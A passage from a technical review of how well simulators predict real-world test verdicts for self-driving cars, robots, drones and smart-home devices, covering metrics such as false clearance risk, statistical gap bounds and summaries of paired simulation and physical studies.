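μr and μg are the average features of the real and the generated pictures. Σr and Σg are the covariances, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A FID of zero means that the two collections have the same averages and covariances.

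FID does not depend on which picture belongs to which scenario. It would be zero even if a simulator returned the real photographs in shuffled order, so that the detector received an empty road where a pedestrian was standing. *HanoiWorld* (2026), a paper on a learned driving controller, warns that FID and its counterpart for video may not capture physical plausibility or relevance to planning.

Comparing matched pictures pixel by pixel avoids the shuffling problem, but it counts every pixel equally, whether or not it matters to the detector. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 100 m away is 17 pixels tall and perhaps 5 wide. She takes up about 85 of the 2 million pixels in a high-definition picture, so a simulator that left her out would still get 99.996% of the pixels right. A sky in the wrong shade of grey could change half the pixels without affecting the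 detector.

The next level is the model's output. *RealEngine* (2025) presents a simulator for cameras and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The paper tested planning models on real driving scenes and simulated copies of them, and scored the planned paths. The two scores differed by about 1% of the larger one. This is good agreement, but the test was open-loop, meaning that the model's plan did not move the car or change the next input.

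Small errors can add up in a closed loop. Suppose that simulated lane markings make a model steer half a degree off the lane's true direction. In an open-loop test, each output is wrong by half a degree, which looks negligible. In a closed loop at 20 m/s, a car that holds this heading is 0.87 m off course after five seconds and may have left its lane. But the model may also correct the drift, and then the error does no harm. We can't tell from the open-loop result which will happen, so it is weaker support for closed-loop testing than *RealEngine* suggests.

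To compare behaviour, teams often measure the average distance between the real and simulated cars' paths. *HanoiWorld* points out that such averages can hide rare, serious errors. If 99 simulated runs end 5 cm from where the real car ended and one ends 1.5 m away, the average error is only about 6 cm.

Verdicts can differ even when the paths nearly coincide, for example if the real car stops 5 cm short of the dummy and the simulated car touches it. Verdicts can also match when the cars stop 3 m apart, if both had 20 m to spare. Both cars can also fail for different reasons, for example if the simulated car hits the pedestrian and the real one swerves off the road. The team should therefore record whether each run failed and why.

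*Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a case in which the images alone changed the test result. It ran one driving system through the same scenario three times in the real world, three times in simulation with CARLA's own camera images, and three times in simulation with images rendered from a reconstruction of the real scene. The system completed every run except the three on CARLA's images, so a team with only those results would have reported a false alarm. The case shows that appearance can matter a great deal to a network, but it covers a single scenario, and since nothing failed in reality, it does not show that the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure. Finding out whether appearance matters to a particular network means running that network on the images, since a score like FID may not track what the network uses.

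When behaviour differs, a team will want to know whether the sensors or the vehicle's motion caused it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two with a small physical car on indoor tracks and four set-ups:

- a simulated car with simulated sensor data
- the physical car, driving on simulated sensor data
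- the physical car, driving on real sensor data with virtual objects inserted
- the physical car with nothing simulated

The first two set-ups differ in how the car moves, and the second and fourth differ in what it senses. The study found that sensor data contributed more than motion to the differences in behaviour. That seems plausible for a slow car on an indoor floor, but on an icy road the tyres might matter more.

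All four set-ups ran the driving software on the same workstation, which made the comparison fair. However, an engineer quoted in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, notes that a network may behave differently after it is converted to run on a vehicle's limited hardware, where delays matter more. A paired test that uses the workstation version on both sides will not reveal this difference.

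### Verdict agreement and false clearance risk

Since a robustness test ends in a verdict, the most direct comparison is between verdicts. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two measures. Verdict agreement, which they call verdict fidelity, is

P(simulated verdict = real verdict).

False clearance risk is the chance that a case fails in reality given that it passed in simulation:

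P(real verdict = fail | simulated verdict = pass).

A third measure is the share of real failures that the simulator catches:

P(simulated verdict = fail | real verdict = fail).

The three can give very different impressions of the same simulator. Suppose a team runs 200 paired tests with these results:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 5 | 1 | 6 |
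| Passes in simulation | 5 | 189 | 194 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The verdicts agree in 5 + 189 = 194 of the 200 tests, or 97%. But the simulator catches only 5 of the 10 real failures. Agreement is high mainly because most tests pass in both settings. A program that always printed "pass" would match the real result in 190 tests, or 95%, without catching any of the failures.

The false clearance risk is 5/194, or 2.6%. Without the simulator, the team would expect 10/200, or 5%, of scenarios to fail, so the risk is roughly half as high after a simulated pass. Whether 2.6% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. It may be acceptable for a lawnmower that stops too early, but it clearly isn't for a car that hits people.

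The 2.6% is an estimate from five false clearances. Zhan and colleagues give exact Clopper–Pearson intervals for such rates. The lower end of the 95% interval is the risk at which five or more false clearances in 194 simulated passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the risk at which five or fewer would have that probability. For 5 out of 194 the interval runs from 0.84% to 5.91%, so the data are compatible with a risk more than twice the estimate. The share of real failures caught is far less certain, with an interval from 19% to 81%, because it is based on only ten cases.

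These figures depend on how the team chose its scenarios. Suppose the same simulator detects half of the real failures and raises a false alarm on about one real pass in 190, but the team picks 200 harder scenarios, of which 40 fail in reality. Then 20 scenarios that fail in reality pass in simulation, as do 159 that pass in reality, so the false clearance risk rises to 20/179, or 11%. Zhan and colleagues state that a measured value applies only to the exact conditions that produced it, including the distribution of scenarios, the requirement under test and the moment of measurement. In their tests with smart-home lights, for example, a command could fail if a camera checked the lamp a fraction of a second later but pass if the camera checked after the light had settled.

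A team can also get a distorted picture by repeating only the simulated failures in the real world, which is tempting because failures are interesting and real tests are expensive. In the table, the team would run six real tests, and five would fail as predicted. The simulator would look reliable, but the team would miss the five false clearances, which are all among the 194 passes it did not repeat. To estimate the risk of false clearances, the team also needs to repeat a random sample of the passes.

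Random variation can also make a perfect simulator appear to disagree with reality. If a scenario fails half the time in both, one run of each will agree only half the time (0.5 × 0.5 for two failures plus 0.5 × 0.5 for two passes). In their review of the 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise separate simulator randomness from the gap between simulation and reality, but note that the randomness makes the gap harder to measure. Teams that can repeat the scenario enough times in both settings can avoid this problem by comparing failure rates.

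The real-world verdict also needs a trustworthy oracle. Zhan and colleagues use a camera as evidence only after checking that it can distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one by a set margin. If the camera fails this check or part of the record is missing, they record an abstention instead of a verdict. They exclude abstentions from both measures but always report their number, since a team could otherwise improve its agreement by omitting inconvenient tests without disclosing it.

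Even a few missing verdicts can leave a wide range of possible error rates. If the team in the example had ten more simulated passes with no usable real verdict, the share of false clearances among all 204 passes could be anywhere from 2.5% (5/204) to 7.4% (15/204).

### Agreement about which model is better

A company that has to choose between detectors may care only about their order. Rank correlation measures whether the simulator puts them in the same order as reality. One common version, Spearman's, is

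ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose five detectors miss 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of pedestrians in simulation, and 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20% in reality. The rank correlation is 1, so the simulator is useful for choosing among the detectors. But it is a poor guide to whether any of them is safe, because every real miss rate is four times the simulated one.

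If the simulator swaps the two best of five detectors and ranks the rest correctly, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The correlation is high, but a company relying on this ranking would buy the second-best detector. High correlations are also more likely to occur by chance when there are few models. With five models, five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.9, so a random order reaches that level about 4% of the time. With three models, a random order is exactly right one time in six.

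A good rank correlation is therefore evidence only that the simulator is suitable for choosing between models like those in the comparison. Zhan and colleagues observe that earlier robotics and driving researchers mostly studied whether simulations predict reality in general, which leaves open whether a particular pass in simulation would also be a pass in the real world.

### Bounding the gap in a continuous measure

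Pass/fail results don't show how close a run came to failure. A car that misses a pedestrian by 5 cm and one that misses her by 5 m both pass. If the team instead records the closest distance in each run, it can measure the gap in every paired test as the difference between the simulated and real closest distances, then look for a bound that holds in nearly all cases.

One way to measure agreement is to draw scenarios at random and record the largest gap between the simulator and the real world. If N scenarios are drawn independently, the probability that they all miss the 1% of cases with the largest gaps is 0.99ᴺ. Only then would the largest recorded gap be too small to cover 99% of cases. The smallest sample that brings this probability below 5% is N = 299, which gives 0.0495. After 299 scenarios, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of cases exceed the largest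 gap it saw. The same calculation earlier gave 299 runs for detecting a one-in-a-hundred failure, because a gap in the largest 1% is also a one-in-a-hundred event that random sampling might miss.

Suppose the largest gap among 299 paired tests is 0.4 m. If a new scenario, drawn in the same way, has a simulated closest distance of 1 m, the team might expect the real car to keep at least 0.6 m away. The 99% applies to all scenarios together, so if near misses make up only 1% of scenarios, the bound could fail in every one of them and still hold overall. A team that cares about near misses should sample enough of them to calculate a separate bound for them. The method also does not limit the size of the gap in the remaining 1% of scenarios.

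Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, prove the general form. With N independent samples, the largest gap seen covers at least a share 1 − ε of cases with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Setting ε = 0.01 and N = 299 gives the 95% above. Their own gap is the difference between a robot's measured position and heading after a short time and those predicted by a very simple model of its motion, rather than a closest distance. They used 600 samples for small wheeled robots, which covers 99.5% of cases with 95% confidence, and 100 for a four-legged robot, which covers 97% with the same confidence. They took 2,400 measurements of the wheeled robots in total and confirmed that the bound from the first 600 was large enough for 99.5% of them.

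They then tested controllers in a simulator that added random errors up to this bound, and chose ones that appeared safe in at least 99% of simulated cases. On the physical machines, all 40 runs with wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded. This is encouraging, but even with 40 successes, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

The bound also applies only to a single short step, while the simulated runs could last 200 steps. If 0.5% of steps exceeded the bound, independently of each other, about 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one such step (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). One slightly larger error need not cause a crash, but the per-step guarantee does not extend to whole runs. Using the closest distance over a whole run as the measure avoids this problem, but each sample then requires a complete real run.

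The proof assumes that the samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and both assumptions are easy to break. If a team gets its 299 pairs by driving about 30 times past each of ten junctions, and the gap hardly varies within a junction, it has closer to ten independent samples than 299. Ten samples cover only 74% of cases with 95% confidence. Akella and colleagues sent their robots to random positions and gave them random commands for a while between measurements, so that each measurement would be nearly independent of the last. Inputs from a guided fuzzer don't meet the assumptions, because the fuzzer picks each one based on earlier results.

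The bound assumes a fixed distribution, so a bound from summer driving does not cover snow. A new version of the simulator or the driving software may also change the gaps, making the old samples invalid for the bound. The instrument that measures the real distance must have an error much smaller than the gap.

A team can search deliberately for the worst case if it is willing to make other assumptions. In an earlier paper, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth statistical surface to the gaps measured so far and runs the next test where the gap might be largest. They then subtracted the largest expected gap from the worst expected performance in simulation. If the simulator's worst average clearance is 0.9 m and the largest average gap is 0.3 m, the real average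 clearance should be at least 0.6 m in every kind of situation tested.

This reaches situations that random sampling would seldom draw. But it concerns averages over repeated runs, so a single run can be worse. It also requires the team to assume in advance how smoothly the gap varies from one situation to the next. A driving system that works at one sun angle and fails at a slightly different one may violate that assumption.

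### Can a simulator be validated at all?

Some scientists deny that anyone can validate a simulator of the real world, however many paired tests agree. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known case in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, with examples from groundwater and geochemistry. They argue that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated terms can interfere. The natural world is an open system, and simulators of it need inputs that nobody has measured completely and depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

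They give the example of a person who says she will stay at home and write if it rains. If it rains and she is out, she may still have described her plans honestly but left out the possibility of a family emergency. If she is at home writing, it is not necessarily raining, because she might have stayed in anyway. Similarly, correct predictions don't prove that a simulator represents the world correctly, because a faulty simulator could have made the same predictions. For example, the fog filter with the doubled exponent was faulty but still matched the coat at 50 m.

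Oreskes and colleagues also object to holding back part of the data to check the tuning, as NASA recommends. In their field, the simulator usually fails to match the held-back data and the modellers adjust it again, so the check becomes part of the tuning. They cite a review of five groundwater studies that compared old predictions with later events, in which none of the models had predicted accurately. They argue that what people call validation is at best confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons. *Ground-water models* (1993) argues that calling a model "validated" makes it seem correct to the public, whatever caveats modellers attach, though few modellers would claim that it is correct.

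The usual reply is that validation means showing enough accuracy for a stated use, as in Sargent's definition, not proving that a model is true. Rykiel (1996) defends this view for ecology in *Testing ecological models*. By this standard, a fog filter might pass if the miss rate on filtered images stays within three percentage points of the miss rate in real fog, by day, at 20 to 100 m. Passing would not show that the filter represents fog correctly because, as Rykiel grants, a simulator can predict well with the wrong mechanism. If the context changes, the team has to validate the filter again.

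*Model Evaluation* (2020) also criticises the notion of confirmation. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, as the fog engineer knows that real fog is uneven, so there is little point in testing whether the whole model is true. Worse, people who believe that a model has been "confirmed" may trust its other results without good reason. The paper suggests asking whether the model is very likely to achieve a particular purpose in a particular type of use. This depends on the users and their methods as well as on the model, and a single success is not enough to show it. Engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* already reason similarly, accepting that a simulator adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

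Oreskes and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that even for a narrow purpose, several different models will fit the available data. They also quote a hydrologist who accepts that modellers may have to loosen a criterion if the data can never meet it, and they ask who decides what is acceptable. That question is awkward when the company that sells the car also builds the simulator and sets the criterion, because it has a financial interest in the answer.

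For robustness testing, the reply seems right about what a team can claim, and the objection about how long the claim lasts. The bound from 299 random pairs holds even if the simulator is right for the wrong reasons, because the proof makes no assumption about how the simulator works. But it requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the sample, which is not guaranteed in an open world. For example, electric scooters appear, cities repaint their junctions, and suppliers change the camera. Evidence can support a claim such as "validated for daytime fog on these roads, with this camera, on last winter's data", but the claim needs a date for the next check.

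## What tests run both in simulation and in the physical world have found

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual street and in a laboratory. The project examined how well existing test methods work on a vehicle that contains machine learning. The cart detects people, vehicles and other objects with a neural network called YOLO, and measures their distance with a stereo camera and a LiDAR. It should slow down when a vehicle ahead gets close, and stop if the gap becomes unsafe. In the laboratory, the cart ran on rollers while testers placed panels in front of it, each printed with a person or a car.

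Bloomfield and colleagues describe the faults they met but do not count how often the simulated and physical tests gave the same verdict. TIGARS is therefore evidence of which kinds of fault occur, but not of how often.

### Faults in the golf cart's two test settings

The virtual street had verification faults. It had to run in real time to test the cart's software properly, but it got through only about 57 seconds of data per minute. At that rate, the data would be about 15 seconds late after five minutes. The LiDAR simulation was too slow to run in full, so the team simulated only the 30 degrees straight ahead, which was enough for its planned tests.

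The timing also varied from test to test, so the runs were not repeatable. If engineers changed the cart's software and a failed test then passed, they could not tell whether the change or the timing was responsible. Bloomfield and colleagues tried delaying all the data to match the slowest source, but this solved only part of the problem. A team can find such faults by timing a few repeated runs, without testing on a road.

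Laboratory tests exposed three problems that the virtual street had not. YOLO often failed to recognise the car on the panel. The LiDAR missed or misplaced an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. After a single brake command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, and it sometimes received that command for an object at a safe distance because its distance estimates jumped from frame to frame. Bloomfield and colleagues trace all three problems to wrong assumptions about how the purchased equipment behaves and where it works, which are validation faults in the virtual street.

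The laboratory was not representative either. The printed car had a wide white border, and YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed", probably because its training pictures showed cars in other surroundings. The room was short, so the team scaled down the cart's speeds and the distances at which it reacted. This changed the cart's response timing, and the distance measurements became erratic, although the sensors had been fairly accurate at the originally specified distances.

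So the missed car may be a false alarm, while the braking problem comes from the cart itself and would probably occur on a road too. Bloomfield and colleagues consider removing "bed" from YOLO's possible answers as a remedy. This might make the cart pass in the laboratory, but it would not show how well YOLO detects real cars.

### Simulated near misses on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same scenarios in simulation and with a full-size car. They built a digital copy of part of a Californian test site in the LGSVL simulator, and used the Apollo driving system in both the simulated and the real car. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy along the pedestrian's path. The oracle counted a run as unsafe if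 the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

The team first simulated 1,294 random combinations of the pedestrian's starting time, walking distance and hesitation. About 2% were unsafe. It chose two failures and five passes from these runs and repeated each on the track two to five times.

| Simulated verdict | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
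|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Fail | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Pass | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Pass | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Pass | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| Pass | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Pass | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%), and in one the car hit the dummy. This is good evidence that simulation can find dangerous situations, since randomly chosen track tests would probably have found far fewer. Of the 15 track runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%). This is much weaker evidence that a pass can be trusted, because the exact 95% interval for the false clearance risk runs from 0.2% to 32%. Even that interval is too narrow, since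 runs of the same scenario are not independent.

The scenario behind the one false clearance had a simulated distance of 5.85 m, the second largest of the seven, so ranking simulated passes by distance alone would have placed it among the safest. Fremont and colleagues had already classed it as marginal because its settings were close to those of simulated failures. This is only one case, but it suggests also checking whether neighbouring scenarios passed in simulation.

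A tester started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, which could explain some of the differences. Fremont and colleagues therefore took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation, with one metre or one second equal to one unit. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units but from each other by only 1 to 4, so most of the difference must have had another cause. For instance, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled uphill driving imprecisely.

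The results also provide more evidence about Apollo's planning than about its neural networks. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe track runs to the planner, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking her. They attribute one to a wrong prediction of where she would walk. Only the collision resulted from a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second.

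### A model car with damaged camera images

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran many more pairs of simulated and physical tests by using a smaller vehicle. Their Donkey Car is one sixteenth of full size and drove at up to 5 km/h round an 11 m indoor track, which they also modelled in a simulator. They tested three kinds of neural network for steering the car. They corrupted the camera images with 19 filters, including fog, blur and noise, each at five strengths, which gave 285 configurations across the three networks. Another 36 configurations added an adversarial pattern to every image to push the steering left or right. They ran each of the 321 configurations for one lap in simulation and one on the real track.

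The oracle checked whether the car left the road and whether it recovered. In simulation, it read the car's true position. On the real track, a separate network estimated the position from the camera image, with an average error of 2.3 cm on a road 52 cm wide.

In 58% of the filter configurations, the simulated and real laps had equally severe outcomes. The real outcome was worse in 27% and the simulated one in 15%. Overall failure rates were similar, with 197 of the 285 simulated laps failing (69%) and 206 of the real ones (72%). A simulator can therefore give nearly the right overall failure rate even when many of its individual results are wrong.

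A team deciding which physical tests to skip needs to know how often a simulated pass fails on the real track. Stocco and colleagues analysed 86 simulated passes, and 25 of them, or 29%, failed on the track. To look for a warning sign in the simulated runs, they ran each network repeatedly on the same picture with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and measured how much its steering varied. A team that repeated on the track only the 42 passes with above-median variation would find 21 of the 25 failures. Stocco and colleagues report 5% missed failures, but they divide the four misses by all 86 passes. Of the 44 tests that the team would skip, four would fail on the track, or 9%. That is a useful reduction from 29%, but probably too high a risk for a real car.

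Adversarial attacks did less harm on the real track than in simulation. Of the 36 real laps, 16 went better than their simulated counterparts and none went worse. Stocco and colleagues conclude that such attacks can be tested reliably in simulation alone, but the data hardly support this. Only four simulated laps under attack passed. All four also passed on the real track, but with so few, the chance that a lap that passes in simulation fails on the real track could be as high as 60%.

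Two features of the study's design limit what these numbers show. Each kind of network had one version trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones, so a mismatch between simulated and real results may come from the training rather than the simulator. The fog on the real track was added with a filter, so the study tested whether a simulated car and track can stand in for real ones, but not whether artificial fog can stand in for real fog.

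The steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the physical world, but the cars' positions on the road differed. This supports the earlier warning that a model's outputs can match in an open-loop comparison even when its driving differs.

### Fuzzed faults and replayed flights with drones

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used physical drones to repeat six faults that a fuzzer, SaFUZZ, had found in simulation. SaFUZZ looks for faults that occur when a small drone changes flight mode, and its oracle is based on rules about which changes should happen. Four of the six faults appeared again on the physical drones. The other two were false alarms, which concerned the drone's reaction to the boundary of its permitted area and its emergency behaviour.

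Reproducing four of six simulated failures in physical tests is encouraging for a fuzzer, though the 95% interval runs from 22% to 96%. Because the physical tests covered only failures found in simulation, they don't measure how often the simulator passes a system that would fail in the real world. The developers can test repairs for the four reproduced faults in simulation with more confidence, and they know two functions for which the simulator needs work.

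*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a test that began with a real drone flight past a cargo container. A search program then changed the size, position and rotation of an obstacle in the Gazebo simulator until the simulated drone followed a similar path. With one starting point, the average distance between the real and simulated paths, on a measure that reflects the worst separation, fell from 6.87 m to 1.14 m; with another, it fell from 2.25 m to 1.05 m. By a second measure, the two paths matched almost as closely as repeated runs of one simulation match each other.

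MazraehKhatiri concludes that the search replicated the flight faithfully. It did replicate the path, but ten repetitions of the search produced different obstacles, although there was only one container. A wrong obstacle can compensate for an error in the simulated drone, just as the wrong fog brightness compensated for the doubled exponent in the fog filter. A stricter test would give the simulated container its true size and position and then compare the paths.

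In a second experiment, the program started from a safe simulated flight, added an obstacle, and moved it until the flight became unsafe. In the resulting scenario, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 84%. All of these runs were simulated, so it is not known whether a real drone would crash there.

### Whether simulated rankings hold on a robot

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether the better of two models in simulation is also the better one on a robot. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles into the Habitat simulator. Nine trained navigation models drove a small wheeled robot between the same points in the simulator and in the real room. Each model ran five routes in each of three room layouts and repeated each route three times, for a total of 405 runs in each setting. A run succeeded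 if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal, and a LiDAR located the robot to within about 7 cm.

Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every model succeeded nearly every time in simulation, so the simulator could not separate good models from bad ones. A score that also rewards short routes had a correlation of 0.60, but it still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

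Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the virtual robot hit a wall, it slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Some models had learned in training to slide round corners, taking shortcuts that are impossible in a real room. One such model had a route score of 0.80 with sliding on, 0.44 with sliding off, and 0.58 on the real robot. Sliding was a deliberate feature, common in simulators because it makes them easier for people to control, so for this use it was a validation fault rather than a bug.

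Kadian and colleagues then tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, but left five pairs in the wrong order. These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers used the same real runs to choose the combination and to score it. Most of the improvement is still likely to be real, because there is a good independent reason to switch sliding off. The study covered only one room, one robot and nine similar models, so it is unknown how far the improvement extends beyond them.

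Models that score higher on a simulated benchmark can tend to do worse on real robots. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image-processing networks on four tasks with a robot arm and a three-fingered robot hand. Their scores on CortexBench, an existing simulated benchmark, had a correlation of −0.475 with their results on the real robots. For the study's own simulations, set up to resemble the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

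### Smart-home lights and the moment of the check

In the SimVerity experiments, Zhan and colleagues compared a simulator called SimuHome with real smart lights in a home. Each trial switched a light on or off and checked the result after a set delay of at least 0.05 seconds. A fixed script gave the commands in the main 240 trials, so these trials test the simulator and not an AI agent. In another 32 trials, an AI planner chose the commands. SimuHome returned a pass in every trial of both sets, and the table gives the number that failed in the home.

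| What the test checked | Fixed script, 240 trials | AI planner, 32 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The result when the software reported completion | 240 | 32 |
| The light's state according to the software after the delay | 20 | 4 |
| The light as the camera saw it after the delay | 42 | 12 |
| The light once everything had settled | 0 | 0 |

The same simulated passes thus had a false clearance risk of 17.5% if the light had to look correct after the delay, and 0% if it only had to become correct eventually. At delays of up to a quarter of a second, all the visible failures followed commands to switch off. That delay hardly matters for a lamp, but a car moving at 20 m/s travels 5 m in a quarter of a second.

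Zhan and colleagues next tried to predict which passes would fail. For each combination of check, action and set-up, their method estimates the risk as (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k is the number of failures among n earlier passes. With no failures in ten passes, the estimate is 0.5/11, or about 5%. They fixed the method in advance and applied it to a new set-up, in which opening or closing a door switched a lamp. The passes in this set-up came from the home's real control software with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

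The camera recorded 7 failures in the first 36 trials and 31 in 96 later trials. Zhan and colleagues evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Prediction method | First 3 sessions | Later 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (assume a 1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
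| Failure rates by set-up and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of each device's usual response times | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity | 0.111 | 0.088 |

SimVerity beat the rates by set-up and delay in all 11 sessions, but six of the last eight sessions had exactly the same results in all 12 trials and so added little new evidence. The simple lookup beat SimVerity in seven of those eight. All eight took place on one day with curtains controlling the light, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that their method may do better when conditions change. In the first three sessions, under natural light, SimVerity scored better than the lookup, but the difference was within the uncertainty. On this evidence, the lookup is the better starting point for a team that can time its own devices.

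A second simulator, S5-HES, caught none of the failures that SimuHome missed. Zhan and colleagues compared its verdicts with stored results from 160 of the light trials. S5-HES works in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it had no verdict for the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. In the other 120, its verdicts all matched SimuHome's, and both simulators passed the same 21 visible failures. Requiring both to pass lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded those 40 trials.

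The audit also ran at two other sites, an office with 120 trials and a second home with 80, and found no false clearances. At both, the software updated a light's reported state only after the device had confirmed the change. But the cameras there could not reliably measure delays of less than a second, so checks that depended on measuring them returned no verdict. The results from these sites therefore do not contradict the 42 failures, which occurred in checks of this kind.

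Simulated and physical tests are also harder to pair when an AI agent chooses the actions. One agent followed the intended scenario in 23 of 32 trials, took different actions in six and did nothing in three. In those nine trials, a difference in verdict could come from the agent's choices rather than the simulator.

### Mismatches that recur

Timing causes trouble in most of these studies. In addition to the golf cart's late data and the slow lights, Apollo ran on different computers in the simulator and in the car, which can change when it reacts. The Donkey Car's wheels responded a little after each steering command, a delay its simulator lacked. Timing faults are often cheap to measure, so teams should look for them before spending money on better graphics.

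Sensors cause a second group of mismatches. The Donkey Car's networks were less certain on real images than on simulated ones, and Stocco and colleagues suspect that noise and changing light were the cause. In the smart home, opening and closing a door 20 times should have produced 40 changes of state, but the system recorded 85. When somebody switched on a television without going through the system, the system still reported the wrong state more than two minutes later.

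Errors in simulated motion include the robot's sliding along walls and the car's turning too sharply. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, also lists errors in simulating friction and the bending or squashing of materials. Motion errors may matter more than the paired tests suggest, because few of those tests involved high speeds, slippery ground or soft objects.

The oracle can also hide a mismatch, as the later check of the smart lights did, or create one. In the track tests, the 2.5 m rule was measured from the car's centre, which was 2.1 m from the front bumper and 0.95 m from the side. A pedestrian 0.4 m in front of the bumper and one 1.55 m from the door were therefore both at the limit, and some of the "unsafe" runs were not close to a collision. A team should decide what counts as a failure, and when to check for it, before attributing a mismatch to the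 simulator.

### Whether higher fidelity helps

More detail in a simulation helps when it concerns something that affects the test's verdict. When Kadian and colleagues removed 5% of the triangles in their scanned model of a room, the correlation between simulated and real results fell by 23%. But adding random error to the robot's movements, which sounds more realistic than perfect motion, made the simulator worse at predicting real results. They suspect that the errors, which they took from other people's measurements, did not match those of their robot. In the study of robot arms and hands, the gain from a simulation that resembled the real experiments also came from matching particular conditions rather than from detail in general.

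Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, argue that training in a lower-fidelity simulator can work better for real robots. They trained networks to guide a four-legged robot through buildings. One version of the simulator calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second, while a simpler version moved the robot directly to its next position. In an office lobby, networks trained with the simpler version reached the goal in all 15 real runs. Networks trained with detailed physics succeeded in 40% or about 67% of runs, depending on the simulator.

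Truong and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the simple version ran so much faster that the networks got about ten times as much training experience in less than half the time. Second, networks trained with detailed physics adapted to errors in that physics, and they did badly when moved to another detailed simulator.

This is evidence about training and does not show that a simple simulator is better for testing. A network can learn well from a crude simulator that would be useless for predicting its failures. Testers still have a small reason for caution, because the study's simulation appears to have ranked the two groups trained with detailed physics in the wrong order. One group succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and 40% of real ones, and the other in 20% of simulated runs and about 67% of real ones. With only 15 real runs per group, the true order is uncertain.

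The simple version worked because the robot already had a reliable walking controller from its manufacturer, so the network only had to choose a direction and speed. Truong and colleagues accept that detailed physics is essential for tasks such as handling objects with fingers or learning to walk. Some tests also need detailed physics, because a simulator that moves a robot without simulating its legs cannot be used to check whether the robot will trip.

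## Simulators that are themselves learned models

Engineers wrote the rules for most of the simulators described so far, for example that a car brakes at 8 m/s² or that fog dims light exponentially. A tester can check the code against those rules. A learned simulator gets its behaviour from data instead. Video models now simulate the surroundings of cars and robots, and language models simulate the tools and users that a software agent interacts with.

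### How a world model tests a policy

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far and an action. Engineers train one for driving on camera video recorded with the driver's steering and braking. The network receives a few seconds of video and the next recorded action, and predicts the frames that follow. Training adjusts its parameters to bring the predicted frames closer to the recorded ones. After training, it can also generate video for actions that no driver took.

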